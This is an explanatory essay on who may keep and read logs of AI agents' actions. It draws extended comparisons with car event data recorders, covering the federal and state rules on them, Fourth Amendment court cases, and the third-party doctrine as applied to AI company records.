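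Managers may treat records of AI use as grounds for dismissal, as at least one employer has. In August 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* that he had given engineers until the end of the week to sign up for the company's AI coding assistants. Some who hadn't signed up, and had no good reason, lost their jobs. That decision required only a list of who had signed up, which is far less intrusive than reading what people typed. One company's conduct doesn't show how common such dismissals are, or how often employers read what their staff type.

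These records can also be a poor measure of work. An engineer who writes one careful instruction will leave a shorter log than a colleague who needs ten attempts, so a manager who rewards activity would favor the colleague.

An employer might offer to replace names with numbers, but Pham and colleagues' result for developers suggests that this would offer little protection inside a team. The attack worked on a group of about 30 people. The study didn't test an employer, but an employer usually has plenty of signed writing from each employee to compare.

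### When a log protects people

Deleting every log would hurt people too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) argues that people who delegate a task should be able to see what the agent did with their authority and contest the result. Companies also depend on the people affected to report incidents that automated monitors miss, and those people will struggle to prove their reports without a record.

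The argument for a log is strongest when an agent has done something specific to someone, such as spending money, sending a message or changing a booking. Without a log, Dana can show that $80 left her account but not that she never approved the payee. A patient whose appointment the agent cancelled may have even less evidence. A log can also help an employee show that she asked the agent to delete one file and it deleted a folder, but only if she can read the log as well as her employer.

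The argument for fuller logging is much weaker for the harms in this section. A fuller activity log doesn't help the victim of a breach, and it gives the thief more to take. Someone who suspects that a company has sold or misused a log needs a record of who opened it, which can be short and contain almost nothing about Dana's life. A stored description of her seizures doesn't protect Dana's sister, and a fuller log doesn't help people who avoid the assistant because it records them.

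The protection also tends to weaken over time. Dana will probably notice a missing $80 within weeks, though some incidents, like Anthropic's, take months to surface. But her emails remain worth stealing for as long as the company keeps them.

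## How does a car's event data recorder limit what it keeps?

Car makers have faced a smaller version of this problem since the first event data recorders (EDRs) appeared in the 1970s. An EDR saves a few seconds of technical data around a crash. The car's sensors measure speed and braking throughout a drive, but the recorder discards nearly all of this data within seconds. If Dana drove forty minutes to her clinic without a collision, the recorder would save nothing about the trip.

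### From buffer to locked memory

The recorder is usually part of the module that controls the air bags, and it uses measurements the car already takes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, explains the process in its 2006 rule, *Event Data Recorders*, and in a 2024 amendment with the same title.

1. **Buffer.** During a drive, the recorder writes its measurements to a rolling buffer, temporary memory that continually overwrites its oldest contents. The last few seconds are always available, and everything earlier is gone.
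2. **Trigger.** The recorder saves an event if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds, or if an air bag deploys.
3. **Write.** The recorder adds data from the impact itself and copies the whole record to permanent memory. The crash may already have cut off the battery, so one or more capacitors store enough energy to finish the job.
4. **Lock.** If an air bag deployed, the recorder locks the record so that nothing can overwrite it.

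Records of less severe events have weaker protection against being overwritten. *Code of Federal Regulations Title 49. Transportation § 49.563.9 Data capture* (FindLaw, 2025) requires the recorder to save up to two events in which no air bag deployed. When the recorder has no free space, the manufacturer can choose whether a new event replaces an earlier one without air bag deployment or goes unrecorded. The section sets no deletion date, so the record of a bump in a car park could remain for years.

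The trigger determines which collisions leave a record. NHTSA first proposed a change of only 0.8 km/h within 20 milliseconds, then settled on the much higher figure. A high trigger keeps ordinary driving out of permanent memory, but a car that hits a pedestrian may not slow down enough to reach it. The recorder also checks each direction separately, so a car that changes speed by 7 km/h lengthwise and 7 km/h sideways doesn't reach the trigger, even though its overall change is 9.9 km/h. Insurance researchers suggested adding automatic emergency braking as a trigger, but NHTSA considered that outside the scope of its 2024 rule.

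### What the federal rule requires

NHTSA's rule on event data recorders (49 CFR Part 563) applies only to light vehicles whose makers choose to fit one. NHTSA estimated that 99.5% of model year 2021 light vehicles had a recorder that complied with the rule. In 2012 the agency proposed making recorders compulsory, but it dropped the proposal in 2019 because almost every new car already had one.

Every recorder must save 15 data elements, including the car's speed, the position of the throttle or accelerator, whether the brake was on, whether the driver had fastened the seat belt, and how much the impact changed the car's speed. Manufacturers may also record elements from a second list, such as steering and engine speed, but they must use the rule's format.

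Part 563 also fixes the range, accuracy and resolution of each element, so that investigators can compare records from different makes of car. The record must survive standard front and side crash tests and remain readable for 10 days afterwards. Manufacturers must ensure that a tool for reading it is available to buy, and must tell owners in the manual that the car has a recorder. Part 563 does not cover who may legally use that tool.

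The required elements do not include names, locations or conversations, and NHTSA's definition of an EDR excludes audio and video. If Dana ran a red light, the record could show that she never braked, but not whether she had a seizure or was looking at her phone. Investigators would have to learn that from Dana, a witness or a doctor.

However, these requirements only guarantee investigators a minimum record. General Motors (GM) told NHTSA that its latest recorder saves 46 elements from before a crash, and Part 563 does not stop manufacturers from logging other data elsewhere in the car.

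### What NHTSA cut in 2006

NHTSA's first proposal, in 2004, would have required a larger record. Car makers objected to the cost and complexity, and the agency reduced several requirements before issuing the final rule. The table shows four of the changes and the reasons NHTSA gave.

| | Proposed in 2004 | Adopted in 2006 | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time before the crash | 8 seconds | 5 seconds | Less data to write and less work for the processor, with little expected loss of quality |
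| Time after the crash begins | 0.5 seconds | 0.25 seconds | A quarter of a second captures the largest change in speed 95% of the time; 0.15 seconds is too short |
| Impacts saved from one crash | Three | Two | About 580,000 vehicles a year have exactly two significant impacts in a crash; about 6,000 have three or more |
| Measure of severity | Acceleration | Change in speed | Acceleration produces about five times as much data, and change in speed is enough for investigators |

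File size mattered partly because a severe crash can cut the power before the recorder finishes writing. A smaller file is more likely to be saved in full.

The five-second limit had the least evidence behind it. NHTSA believed the shorter period would be good enough but had not measured how much information investigators would lose. SAE International, an engineers' association, later described the cut from 8 seconds to 5 as a balance between safety data and drivers' privacy. In the 2006 rule, however, NHTSA attributed the cut to the load on memory and the processor. It did tell people worried about privacy that a "very brief snapshot" would meet its needs, but it did not give privacy as its reason for choosing five seconds. A limit that depends on the cost of memory is likely to loosen as memory gets cheaper, and the five-second limit was eventually loosened.

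### Testing the five-second limit

In 2015 Congress told NHTSA to study how much time a recorder should cover for investigators to find the cause of a crash, and then to set the period accordingly. NHTSA commissioned researchers at Virginia Tech to do the study. *Event Data Recorder Duration Study* (Chen, Tatem and Gabler, 2022) examined rear-end, intersection and road-departure crashes, which together account for about 70% of passenger vehicle crashes.

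The researchers began with 1,583 recorder files from real crashes. If a file showed the driver already braking five seconds before impact, the recorder had missed the start of the braking. They applied the same test to steering.

Those files could show that five seconds was too short, but not how long would be enough. To find that out, the researchers used two earlier studies that had recorded people driving in everyday traffic. They measured how long drivers took to close in on the car ahead, to approach and cross an intersection, or to drift out of a lane and recover.

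| Type of crash | Recorder missed the start of braking | Recorder missed the start of steering | Time that covers 90% of the driving actions studied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rear-end | 35% | 80% | 12.3 seconds |
| Intersection | 35% | 64% | 16.0–18.6 seconds, depending on width |
| Road departure | 35% | 88% | 6.0 seconds |

The steering percentages come from only 44 rear-end crashes, 109 intersection crashes and 50 road departures. The researchers also treated the first nonzero steering angle as the start of a manoeuvre, so they could have counted drivers who were just following a bend. SAE pointed out that some older recorders missed steering movements of less than 16 degrees. The braking figures come from about 1,500 files and are better evidence that five seconds was too short.

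The case for 20 seconds depends mainly on intersections. Chen and colleagues studied 11,682 intersection crossings, and five seconds of recording would have covered the whole approach and crossing in fewer than 2% of them. For the other two types of crash, 12.3 seconds would have been enough. Nobody knows in advance what kind of crash a car will have, so every recording has to be long enough for the slowest kind.

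The time a driver normally takes to cross an intersection may not be the time an investigator needs to explain a collision there. When Chen and colleagues reconstructed a sample of real intersection crashes, they found that the driver had entered the intersection more than five seconds before impact in only about 13% of them. SAE similarly objected that the study had measured drivers' behaviour rather than the causes of crashes. NHTSA replied that driver error is often the cause, so investigators need to see the driver's actions from the beginning. That is reasonable for a driver who runs a red light, because the mistake happens during the approach. The study also ties the length of the record to something measurable, which NHTSA had not done for the five-second limit.

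### From 11 samples to 201

The December 2024 rule extends the period from 5 seconds to 20 and raises the sampling rate from 2 samples a second to 10. Each data element also has one initial sample, so the totals are:

- Old requirement: 5 seconds × 2 samples + 1 = 11 samples.
- New requirement: 20 seconds × 10 samples + 1 = 201 samples.

The change adds 190 samples for each of seven elements, three required (speed, throttle and brake) and four optional (engine speed, anti-lock braking, stability control and steering). A car that records all seven would store 1,330 more samples per event, which NHTSA estimates would take about 1.33 kilobytes.

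Most of the increase comes from the faster sampling, since 20 seconds at the old rate would have needed only 41 samples per element. NHTSA wanted the higher rate because a driver can press and release the brake in less than half a second, and a recorder that takes two samples a second may miss it. More frequent samples can also help investigators identify a driver who pressed the wrong pedal. The duration study did not try to find the best rate, so the choice of 10 samples a second depends more on NHTSA's own reasoning.

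### Objections and delay

Car makers and their suppliers questioned the need for the change and criticised its cost. GM had already extended its record to eight seconds and said this was more than enough. SAE argued that the extra time would almost always show a car driving steadily. It added that many cars in the study lacked newer safety systems that might have prevented the crash or intervened within the last five seconds.

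A longer record also takes more memory and more time to write, so some recorders would need larger capacitors to keep working after the battery failed. GM calculated that its record would grow from about 720 bytes per event to 8,260 if all 46 of its elements followed the new timing. NHTSA replied that only the elements listed in Part 563 had to follow it. SAE also warned that a full test would need a crash facility more than 985 feet long, and NHTSA answered that the car could idle before speeding up.

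The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a manufacturers' group, estimated an average cost of $5.40 per vehicle. NHTSA's estimates ranged from $0.87 for a software update to $2.20 for a full hardware upgrade. The agency could not say how many deaths or injuries the better data would prevent.

Manufacturers also had some leverage because they do not have to fit recorders at all. The Alliance said that some might disable the function if they could not redesign it by the original deadline of September 2027. NHTSA had played down this risk in 2024, but it was one of the reasons the agency delayed the deadline in *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule issued that May. Now 25% of a manufacturer's vehicles with recorders must comply from September 2028, rising each September to 50% in 2029, 75% in 2030 and 100% in 2031. Small manufacturers have until September 2032.

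Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay. It complained that full compliance would come more than a decade after the deadline Congress had set for the rule. In the meantime, a new car can meet the federal standard with five seconds of data.

### NHTSA's answer on privacy

SAE reminded NHTSA that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had warned years earlier against gradually expanding what recorders save. SAE wanted the agency to show that the longer, 20-second recording period had a clear public benefit and to weigh that benefit against drivers' privacy. The Alliance said that 20 seconds of data would include a lot of driver behaviour with no significant bearing on the cause of a crash.

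In the 2024 rule, NHTSA replied that recorders do not save personally identifiable data, and that they regularly overwrite what they capture unless a crash meets the trigger. It said the longer recording period involved no new or substantially changed technology for collecting or sharing identifiable information. It also cited a 2015 federal law under which the data belong to the car's owner or lessee.

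Overwriting is a good answer to fears of constant monitoring, because a year of uneventful trips adds nothing to the permanent record. The claim about identity is weaker. Each recorder is in a particular car, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center had told NHTSA that many recorders saved the full vehicle identification number. NHTSA removes the number's last six characters before releasing crash data, because they could help identify the owner. In its 2026 rule, NHTSA is more careful and says only that Part 563 "does not require" recorders to save identifiable data. Neither rule really addresses the Alliance's complaint about irrelevant behaviour in the extra 15 seconds.

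### The recorder for automated driving

The data that Part 563 requires can show that a car braked, but not whether a person or software was driving it. Another device, the data storage system for automated driving, records which one was driving. NHTSA describes its output as timestamped "flags" that distinguish human from machine operation. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) standard for the device, IEEE 1616.1, covers cars that can drive themselves in at least some conditions.

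UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, lists events that the device must record. The device makes an entry when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, or begins a manoeuvre to bring the car to a safe stop. It also records detected collisions and severe failures of the system or the car. Each entry includes the date and time and, where relevant, the reason, such as the driver overriding the system with the steering wheel.

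American rules do not yet require this. IEEE's vehicle technology group asked NHTSA to adopt its standard, which uses encrypted digital keys to protect the data from tampering while letting the owner and others with a legal right to the data access it. NHTSA declined because the request went beyond the 2026 rule, though it is taking part in UN work on a global regulation for automated driving.

An EDR saves detailed measurements but only for the seconds around a crash. The automated-driving recorder covers every automated trip in full but makes an entry only when something on its list happens. An uneventful hour might produce two entries, one when the system switched on and one when it switched off. A device that saved the car's speed ten times a second would produce 36,000 samples in the same hour.

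An investigator who wants to know who was driving at 3:42 p.m. should find the answer in the last entry before that time, even if the collision was too gentle to trigger the EDR. The entries cannot show how fast the car was going or why the software failed to brake, so the investigator may need both devices. The entries also pose a privacy risk because, as they build up, their dates and times can reveal when somebody travelled, much as the metadata in Dana's log can reveal when she sought medical care.

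## Who may read a car's recorder data?

After a crash, anyone with access to the car and the right cable and software can copy what the recorder saved. NHTSA's rule on recorders doesn't cover who is allowed to do this, and no other federal law did until President Obama signed the Driver Privacy Act on December 4, 2015. Some states had passed their own laws earlier, and state judges had already begun to decide whether police need a warrant.

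### The federal rule

Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's event data recorder belongs to the car's owner or, if the car is leased, to the lessee. The Senate Commerce Committee's report on the bill, *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* (2015), lists five situations in which someone else may retrieve the data.

1. **Court or administrative order.** An authority with jurisdiction approves the retrieval.
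2. **Consent.** The owner or lessee agrees in writing, electronically or in an audio recording. Signing up for a subscription that describes how the data will be retrieved and used also counts.
3. **Federal safety investigation.** NHTSA may use the data but must not disclose the owner's identity. It may give the vehicle identification number only to the manufacturer.
4. **Medical emergency.** Someone needs the data to work out whether people in the crash need help, or to get help to them.
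5. **Traffic safety research.** Researchers must not disclose the owner's identity or the vehicle identification number.

Consent is the widest exception because it covers any purpose. The section that sets these limits contains no penalty for breaking them and doesn't require courts to exclude unlawfully obtained data.

Ownership is an easy rule to apply, but the owner may not be the person the data describe. If Dana crashes her sister's car, the recorder shows how Dana drove, and her sister can give the data to anyone. Hirst Applegate, a Wyoming law firm, points out that the Act requires permission from "an owner", who need not have owned the car when it crashed. On that reading, an insurer that takes over a wrecked car could also consent to a download.

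### How the states differ

California passed the first state law on recorder data in September 2003. An aide to the legislator who wrote it told Automotive Fleet (2003) that the data were supposed to be used for safety, but "different people" now had access to them. An agent's log raises the same worry about reuse.

The table compares the federal Act with California's Vehicle Code section 9951 and New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law section 416-b, using FindLaw's text of each as of January 2026.

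| | Driver Privacy Act | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police, if the owner refuses | Authorisation from a court or administrative authority | Court order | Order from a court or administrative authority |
| Repairs | Owner's consent needed | Dealers and repair technicians need no consent | Dealers and trained technicians at registered shops need no consent |
| Research | Traffic safety | Vehicle safety, including medical research on crashes | Vehicle safety, security and traffic management, including medical research on crashes |
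| Identification number in research | Researchers must not disclose it | Researchers may disclose all of it | Researchers may disclose it without the last four digits |
| Medical emergency | Allowed | No exception | Allowed |

California doesn't treat a vehicle identification number as identifying the owner or driver when someone discloses it for safety research. New York's law, as FindLaw publishes it, removes four digits of the number, while NHTSA removes six characters. Legislators and regulators evidently disagree about how much of the number makes a record personal, even though recorder data are far simpler than a conversation log.

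None of these three laws has an exception for civil discovery, the process in which each side in a lawsuit asks the other for evidence. If Dana sued another driver, the other driver's lawyer would need the owner's consent or a court's approval to download the recorder's data.

Maine's law is looser and allows retrieval when a party requests the data in "routine civil or criminal discovery". It also preserves any duty in an insurance contract to cooperate with the insurer, so a driver who refuses a download could still have trouble with a claim. Police may retrieve the data if they have authority under other statutes or the Constitution, which leaves the courts to decide whether they need a warrant. The federal Act has no matching exceptions for discovery or police, so relying on Maine's alone would be risky.

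### Data that leave the car

The federal Act protects only what NHTSA's rule defines as an event data recorder. The Senate Commerce Committee wanted that term to exclude devices that operate automated vehicles, and the Act does not cover driving data that an ordinary car sends to its maker over a mobile connection. A manufacturer could therefore follow the Act and still collect a much longer history of someone's driving than the recorder holds.

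The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that General Motors and its subsidiary OnStar collected and sold precise location and driving data from millions of vehicles without proper consent. It alleged that they used a misleading sign-up process for the connected-car service and the Smart Driver feature through which they collected the data. Some of the data went to consumer reporting agencies that insurers use, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

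The FTC announced a settlement with GM in January 2025 and finalized the order in January 2026. For five years, GM may not give consumers' location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies. The ban applies even if a customer consents (Fortune, 2025). For 20 years, GM must obtain express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from connected vehicles, with exceptions such as sending a car's location to emergency services. GM must also let customers request a copy or deletion of their data and opt out of most collection of location and driving data.

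The FTC's case was about the misleading sign-up and missing consent, not who owned the data. State recorder laws would not have helped much either. California and New York exempt subscription services from their limits on access if the subscription agreement discloses the recording. A customer who clicks through such an agreement can therefore give up the protection that would apply if a stranger plugged a cable into the car to read the recorder.

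California has separate rules for cameras. *AB 1942* (2010) covers windshield cameras that hold video and audio in a rolling buffer until a crash or unusual movement triggers a save. They may store at most 30 seconds before the trigger and 30 seconds after it, and the owner may disable them. A notice in the car must warn passengers that the camera may record their conversations. The notice is unusual because it protects people who neither own nor drive the car, though it gives them no say over who later hears the recording. According to FindLaw, another California law limits how companies may remove footage from cameras inside the car, but they may still comply with a subpoena, court order or search warrant.

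### Two tests for a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. If downloading recorder data is a search, police usually need a warrant, with exceptions such as consent or an immediate danger of losing the evidence. The amendment does not restrict a download that is neither a search nor a seizure.

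Courts use two tests to decide what counts as a search. Under the reasonable-expectation test, which comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), police conduct a search if they intrude on something that a person expects to be private and society accepts that expectation as reasonable. Under the older physical-intrusion test, which courts also call the trespass test, police conduct a search if they physically intrude on somebody's person, home, papers or belongings to obtain information.

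The US Supreme Court relied on the older test in *United States v. Jones* (2012), after the government attached a GPS tracker to a car. The Court held that *Katz* had added a test without replacing the older one, so meeting either is enough.

In *Automobile Data Recorders and the Future of the Fourth Amendment*, Harper (2020) found an "astonishing degree of variation" in how state courts applied these tests to recorders. The crashes in the five cases below all happened before the Driver Privacy Act became law, so the judges had to rely mainly on the Constitution.

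### Is a download like a brake inspection?

In October 2003, Robert Christmann's car hit and killed a pedestrian in Newark, a village in New York. A state trooper held the car at the roadside, plugged a wire into a socket under the dashboard and copied the recorder's data without Christmann's permission. The car had been going 37 or 38 mph in a 30 mph zone.

In *People v Christmann* (2004), the Justice Court of the Village of Newark accepted the data as evidence. Judge Victor Chambers relied on *People v. Quackenbush* (1996), in which New York's highest court upheld a police inspection of a vehicle's brakes after a fatal crash. That court reasoned that people expect less privacy in a car's mechanical parts, and that the state has an overwhelming interest in investigating deaths on the road. Chambers considered the download less intrusive than the inspection in *Quackenbush*, because the police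 there had kept the vehicle for more than two days and partly dismantled it.

Chambers also thought the trooper had good reason to hurry. The recorder could erase the data after 250 ignition starts, or sooner if the car hit a curb or pothole hard enough.

The comparison with a brake inspection isn't entirely convincing, because worn brakes are a fault in the car, while the recorder shows what the driver did. The data added little in this case, because the trooper had separately calculated a speed of 38 mph from the tyre marks. Chambers found Christmann guilty of speeding but not of failing to take due care.

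### What could an onlooker have seen?

Elva Diaz was drunk when she drove her Chevrolet Tahoe into an oncoming car in California in February 2008, killing its 18-year-old driver. More than a year later, police cut through the carpet under the driver's seat of her impounded truck and downloaded the recorder's data without a warrant. The truck was travelling at 84 mph five seconds before impact and 76 mph one second before, on a road with a 50 mph limit.

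In *The People v. Elva Diaz* (2013), the California Court of Appeal upheld Diaz's conviction. The judges held that she could not expect privacy in her speed or braking on a public road. Police can measure speed with radar, and brake lights show everyone behind a car that it is slowing down. They also held that the truck was the instrument of the crime, so police could examine it much as they might examine bloodstains in a vehicle.

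However, the download also contained data that an onlooker could not have seen. It showed that pressure on the accelerator rose from 31% three seconds before impact to 94% one second before. The court described the data as speed and braking, and did not explain why Diaz had exposed the pedal's position to the public.

The judges also dismissed the physical-intrusion test because the manufacturer had not built the recorder to gather information for the police. That seems to misread *Jones*, which depended on why the government intruded. The officers who cut the carpet wanted information. Diaz had conceded, though, that the police held her truck lawfully, and she had not disputed that they had probable cause (good reason to think they would find evidence). The court added that she would have been convicted on the other evidence anyway.

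Another panel of California judges had disagreed two years earlier in *People v. Xinos*, holding that drivers can reasonably expect privacy in recorder data, as Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *A California Privacy Right in Vehicle Data* (2011) explains. The panel also held that state statutes don't define how far the Fourth Amendment reaches. A later order kept the opinion out of the official reports, and the judges in *Diaz* treated the question as new.

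### Is a recorder like a phone?

Charles Worsham's passenger died in a high-speed crash in Florida in October 2013. Twelve days later, police downloaded the recorder data from his impounded car without a warrant. They applied for one four days later but didn't get it because they had already done the search. Florida had no statute on recorder data at the time, although 17 other states did by 2017.

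In *State of Florida v. Charles Wiley Worsham, Jr* (2017), the Florida District Court of Appeal excluded the data by two votes to one. Judge Gross compared the recorder to a phone, which police generally need a warrant to search. The majority conceded that a recorder holds less information, and less personal information, than a phone. But Worsham's recorder had also saved facts he hadn't shown to the public, such as steering input and how fast the car was rotating. Police needed expensive equipment to extract the data and a specialist to interpret them. The majority thought *Diaz* was wrong to treat everything in a recorder as public, and found further support in the new Driver Privacy Act.

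Judge Forst, who dissented, thought the comparison with a phone was wrong. A phone can contain photographs, passwords and other sensitive records, and its owner usually creates the data and locks it. Worsham probably didn't know that his car had a recorder. The recorder held no location history, and its purpose was road safety. Forst added that a careful person would wipe a phone before selling it but would be unlikely to wipe a car's recorder.

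Forst argues persuasively that the device contained little information. The argument that people can't expect privacy in data they don't know exists is weaker, because they would lose protection whenever a company recorded them without making it obvious. The majority's argument that the data are hard to extract and interpret also becomes weaker as tools improve.

### Who was entitled to be in the car?

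Anthony West was driving his employer's truck in Missouri in July 2015 when it hit a pickup and killed its driver. A police sergeant climbed into the cab, connected a computer to a socket under the dash and downloaded data from the engine's control module. An officer testified that West had agreed to this, but the trial judge was not convinced. The officer's original report didn't mention consent, and the police computer recorded the download almost an hour before West had supposedly given it.

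In *State of Missouri v. Anthony West* (2018), the state argued that West could not expect privacy in a module that he didn't know about and could not read. The Missouri Court of Appeals avoided that question by applying the physical-intrusion test. West lawfully possessed the truck, and the sergeant had entered it to get information. It did not matter that West's employer owned the truck or that West didn't know about the module.

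The judges also rejected the state's claim of urgency. The module kept only three records and overwrote old ones, but police had not shown that they lacked time to get a warrant, and they had returned the next day for a second download.

Police also could not rely on the rule that lets them search a vehicle without a warrant if they expect to find evidence of a crime in it, because they had downloaded the data to find out whether West had committed a crime, without evidence that he had. The sergeant testified that the Driver Privacy Act had since made this routine practice impossible, because drivers usually refused consent and judges refused warrants when there was no criminal charge. His account comes from one police force, but the problem is real, since crash investigators may need the recorder data to learn whether there are grounds for a charge.

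Georgia's highest court reached a similar result in a case with much more at stake for the prosecution. In December 2014, Victor Mobley's Dodge Charger hit a Corvette that was pulling out of a driveway, killing both people in the Corvette. Police at the scene thought the Corvette's driver had probably caused the crash. An investigator then entered the Charger, plugged in a device and found that Mobley had been driving at 97 mph in a 45 mph zone (Georgia Court of Appeals, 2018).

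The next day, police obtained a warrant to remove the recorder, but did not mention the data they already had. Mobley was convicted and sentenced to 15 years, seven of them in prison. The Court of Appeals upheld the conviction. One of its three judges thought there had been no search, because an onlooker could have estimated most of what the recorder showed. The other two thought police would inevitably have obtained the data with a warrant.

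In *Mobley v. The State* (2019), the Supreme Court of Georgia reversed that decision. A car is one of the "effects" that the Fourth Amendment protects, and the investigator had entered it to get information. That was enough to make the download a search, so the justices didn't have to decide whether Mobley could expect privacy in the data, which they called "a close question".

The state also argued that the data might disappear before police could get a warrant, but the crash had set off the Charger's air bags, so the recorder had permanently locked the record. It also wasn't inevitable that police would have downloaded the data lawfully. Nobody was seeking a warrant when the investigator plugged in the device, and officers testified that they usually didn't seek one. The justices worried that police could otherwise excuse almost any search by getting a warrant afterwards.

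The ACLU's *Georgia Supreme Court Rules Police Must Get Warrant to Access Personal Data* describes *Mobley* as the first state supreme court ruling to require a warrant for such data. Prosecutors lost important evidence because of the decision, although the justices accepted that police already had enough reason to get a warrant. Because the record was locked, police would probably have lost nothing by waiting a day. The justices left room for a different result when the data are about to disappear.

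### The same download under each test

Suppose Dana borrows her sister's car and crashes it, and an officer plugs a computer into the dashboard and downloads the recorder data without a warrant. The table shows the result of each of the two tests for this download and some variations on it.

| Situation | Reasonable expectation of privacy | Physical intrusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The officer copies speed and braking | Not a search in *Diaz*; a search in *Worsham*, where the recorder also held other data | A search, as in *West* and *Mobley* |
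| Dana didn't know about the recorder | May weaken her claim | Makes no difference |
| Her sister owns the car | Uncertain for the data; *West* left this open | Dana has a claim if she had the car lawfully |
| The device also holds months of locations | Makes her claim much stronger | Makes no difference |
| The officer gets the data from the manufacturer | Depends on how the court treats records held by a company | No intrusion into the car |

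The intrusion test is more predictable because a court only has to ask what the officer entered or touched, and why. The court doesn't have to guess what drivers expect from a device that most of them have never heard of. But the test gives trivial and intimate data the same protection, and gives no protection if the officer can get a copy elsewhere. Under the expectation test, a court can consider how revealing the data are, but the result depends heavily on the judge.

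In a footnote, the Georgia justices warned that the socket used to read the recorder might also connect to other devices in the car, including ones with location data or data from a phone. Access to those could violate the driver's privacy even if access to the recorder alone would not.

Justice Gorsuch of the US Supreme Court has proposed a third approach, which would protect whatever belongs to a person under the law. The Driver Privacy Act would presumably help a car's owner under that test, while an employee such as West would have a weaker claim to the data. Harper applied the proposal to recorders, concluded that as it stands it would be no more predictable than the present tests, and preferred a series of smaller changes to existing law.

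### Have the courts settled the question since 2019?

Courts still appear to be split over whether recorder data is protected. The US Supreme Court declined to hear *Worsham* in 2017. As of October 2019, Harper counted six opinions from five states, including both decisions in *Mobley*. Four treated recorder data as protected, although *Christmann* still required no warrant. No American appellate court seems to have ruled directly on recorder data since then, though a less prominent decision could exist.

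A trial judge in Ontario, Canada, found that a driver had a reasonable expectation of privacy in recorder data, excluded the evidence and acquitted him of dangerous driving. Prosecutors argued that this expectation ended once police had lawfully seized the car. In *R. v. Attard* (2024), the Ontario Court of Appeal allowed their appeal and ordered a new trial, according to Law Times' *Ruling reverses driver's acquittal for dangerous operation of motor vehicle*. The decision doesn't bind American courts, but it shows that Canadian judges have also disagreed about these devices.

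The disagreement has mattered less to American police since the Driver Privacy Act of 2015. Williams (2023), writing for prosecutors in *Vehicle Data Forensics and Legal Considerations*, reads the Act as requiring either the owner's consent or a court order, such as a search warrant. An officer who gets a warrant first will usually satisfy both the Act and the Constitution.

Whether police skip that step still matters, because courts will often exclude data from a criminal trial if police violated the constitution to get it, but may admit the data if police only breached a statute. The court in *Diaz* noted that it would apply a more forgiving standard to a breach of California's recorder law than to a constitutional error. That law did not cover Diaz's truck anyway, because the truck was built before July 2004.

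### What carries over to agents

The rulings against drivers give little support for unrestricted access to an agent's log. The trial judge in *Diaz* stressed that nobody could record communications on the device, and Judge Forst stressed that Worsham's recorder held no photographs, passwords or location history. An agent's log can hold all of these, and Dana's contains medical details that no onlooker could have seen from the street.

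The statutes are a useful starting point because they list the purposes for which an outsider may read the data and require an order for most others. But ownership is a poor basis for deciding who should control an agent's log. If Dana's employer provided her assistant, the employer might own the account and could consent to a search of her log. If Dana owned the log, she could hand over her sister's email as freely as a car's owner can hand over a record of somebody else's driving.

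Consent through a subscription would be an even bigger loophole for agents. Many of them are subscription services, so most users would lose the protection as soon as they signed up. The GM order is a better model because it requires express consent and bans one harmful use even when customers agree to it.

The exception for safety research would be harder to copy for agent logs, because it relies on removing identities, and deleting the names from Dana's emails would not make them anonymous.

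The cases also show why it helps to preserve a record before deciding who may read it. In *Christmann* the data could disappear, and the judge accepted that as a reason to read them at once. In *Mobley* the recorder had locked the data, so the police had time to ask for a warrant. If a company could lock the relevant part of an agent's log after an incident without reading it, investigators would have a weaker excuse for skipping authorisation.

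The intrusion test applies to agent logs only when people keep them on their own devices. Claude Code saves transcripts on the user's disk, and an OpenClaw user may have a log on a machine at home. Police who searched Dana's laptop for such a file would be intruding on one of her "effects", whether or not she knew the file existed, just as the investigator intruded on Mobley's car.

Gemini's log of the same errand could be on Google's servers, and police could ask Google for a copy without touching anything of Dana's. She would have to rely on a statute or the expectation test. A court applying that test would have to consider the third-party doctrine, which can remove protection from information people give to a company. It would also have to consider *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which limited the doctrine for phone location records.

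## When can courts and police obtain logs held by an AI company?

When police ask Google for Dana's log, the main question is whether a judge has to approve the request first. People who sue an AI company can also ask a court for logs, and they may get far more than the police. In a copyright case against OpenAI, newspapers won an order requiring the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

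### Does sharing data with a company end its privacy?

Police without a warrant asked a phone company to record the numbers a robbery suspect dialled from home. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because the suspect had voluntarily given those numbers to the company. Three years earlier, it had reached the same conclusion about a bank customer's financial records. Lawyers call this rule the third-party doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) points out that reading the doctrine broadly would leave a vast amount of digital information unprotected, because people routinely share data with technology companies by using the companies' products.

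*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Police had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search, because such records reveal a great deal about a person's life and people don't really choose to share them. Phones create the records automatically, and people can hardly manage without a phone. The Court called its decision narrow and left the doctrine in place.

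In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), holding that police conducted a search when they acquired Okello Chatrie's location data, even though he had opted in to Google's Location History and the data covered only about two hours. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police had used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a place at a certain time. Google searched its Location History records and eventually identified three people, including Chatrie. The vote was 6–3, with Justice Alito writing in dissent (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Court did not decide whether the warrant was reasonable and sent that question back to the appeals court (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026).

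The reasoning in *Chatrie* should help Dana. The Court's official summary compares Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. An assistant's log can contain copies of all four. The justices also refused to exempt small amounts of data from protection, so police would struggle to argue that Dana's log is unprotected because they want only one booking from it.

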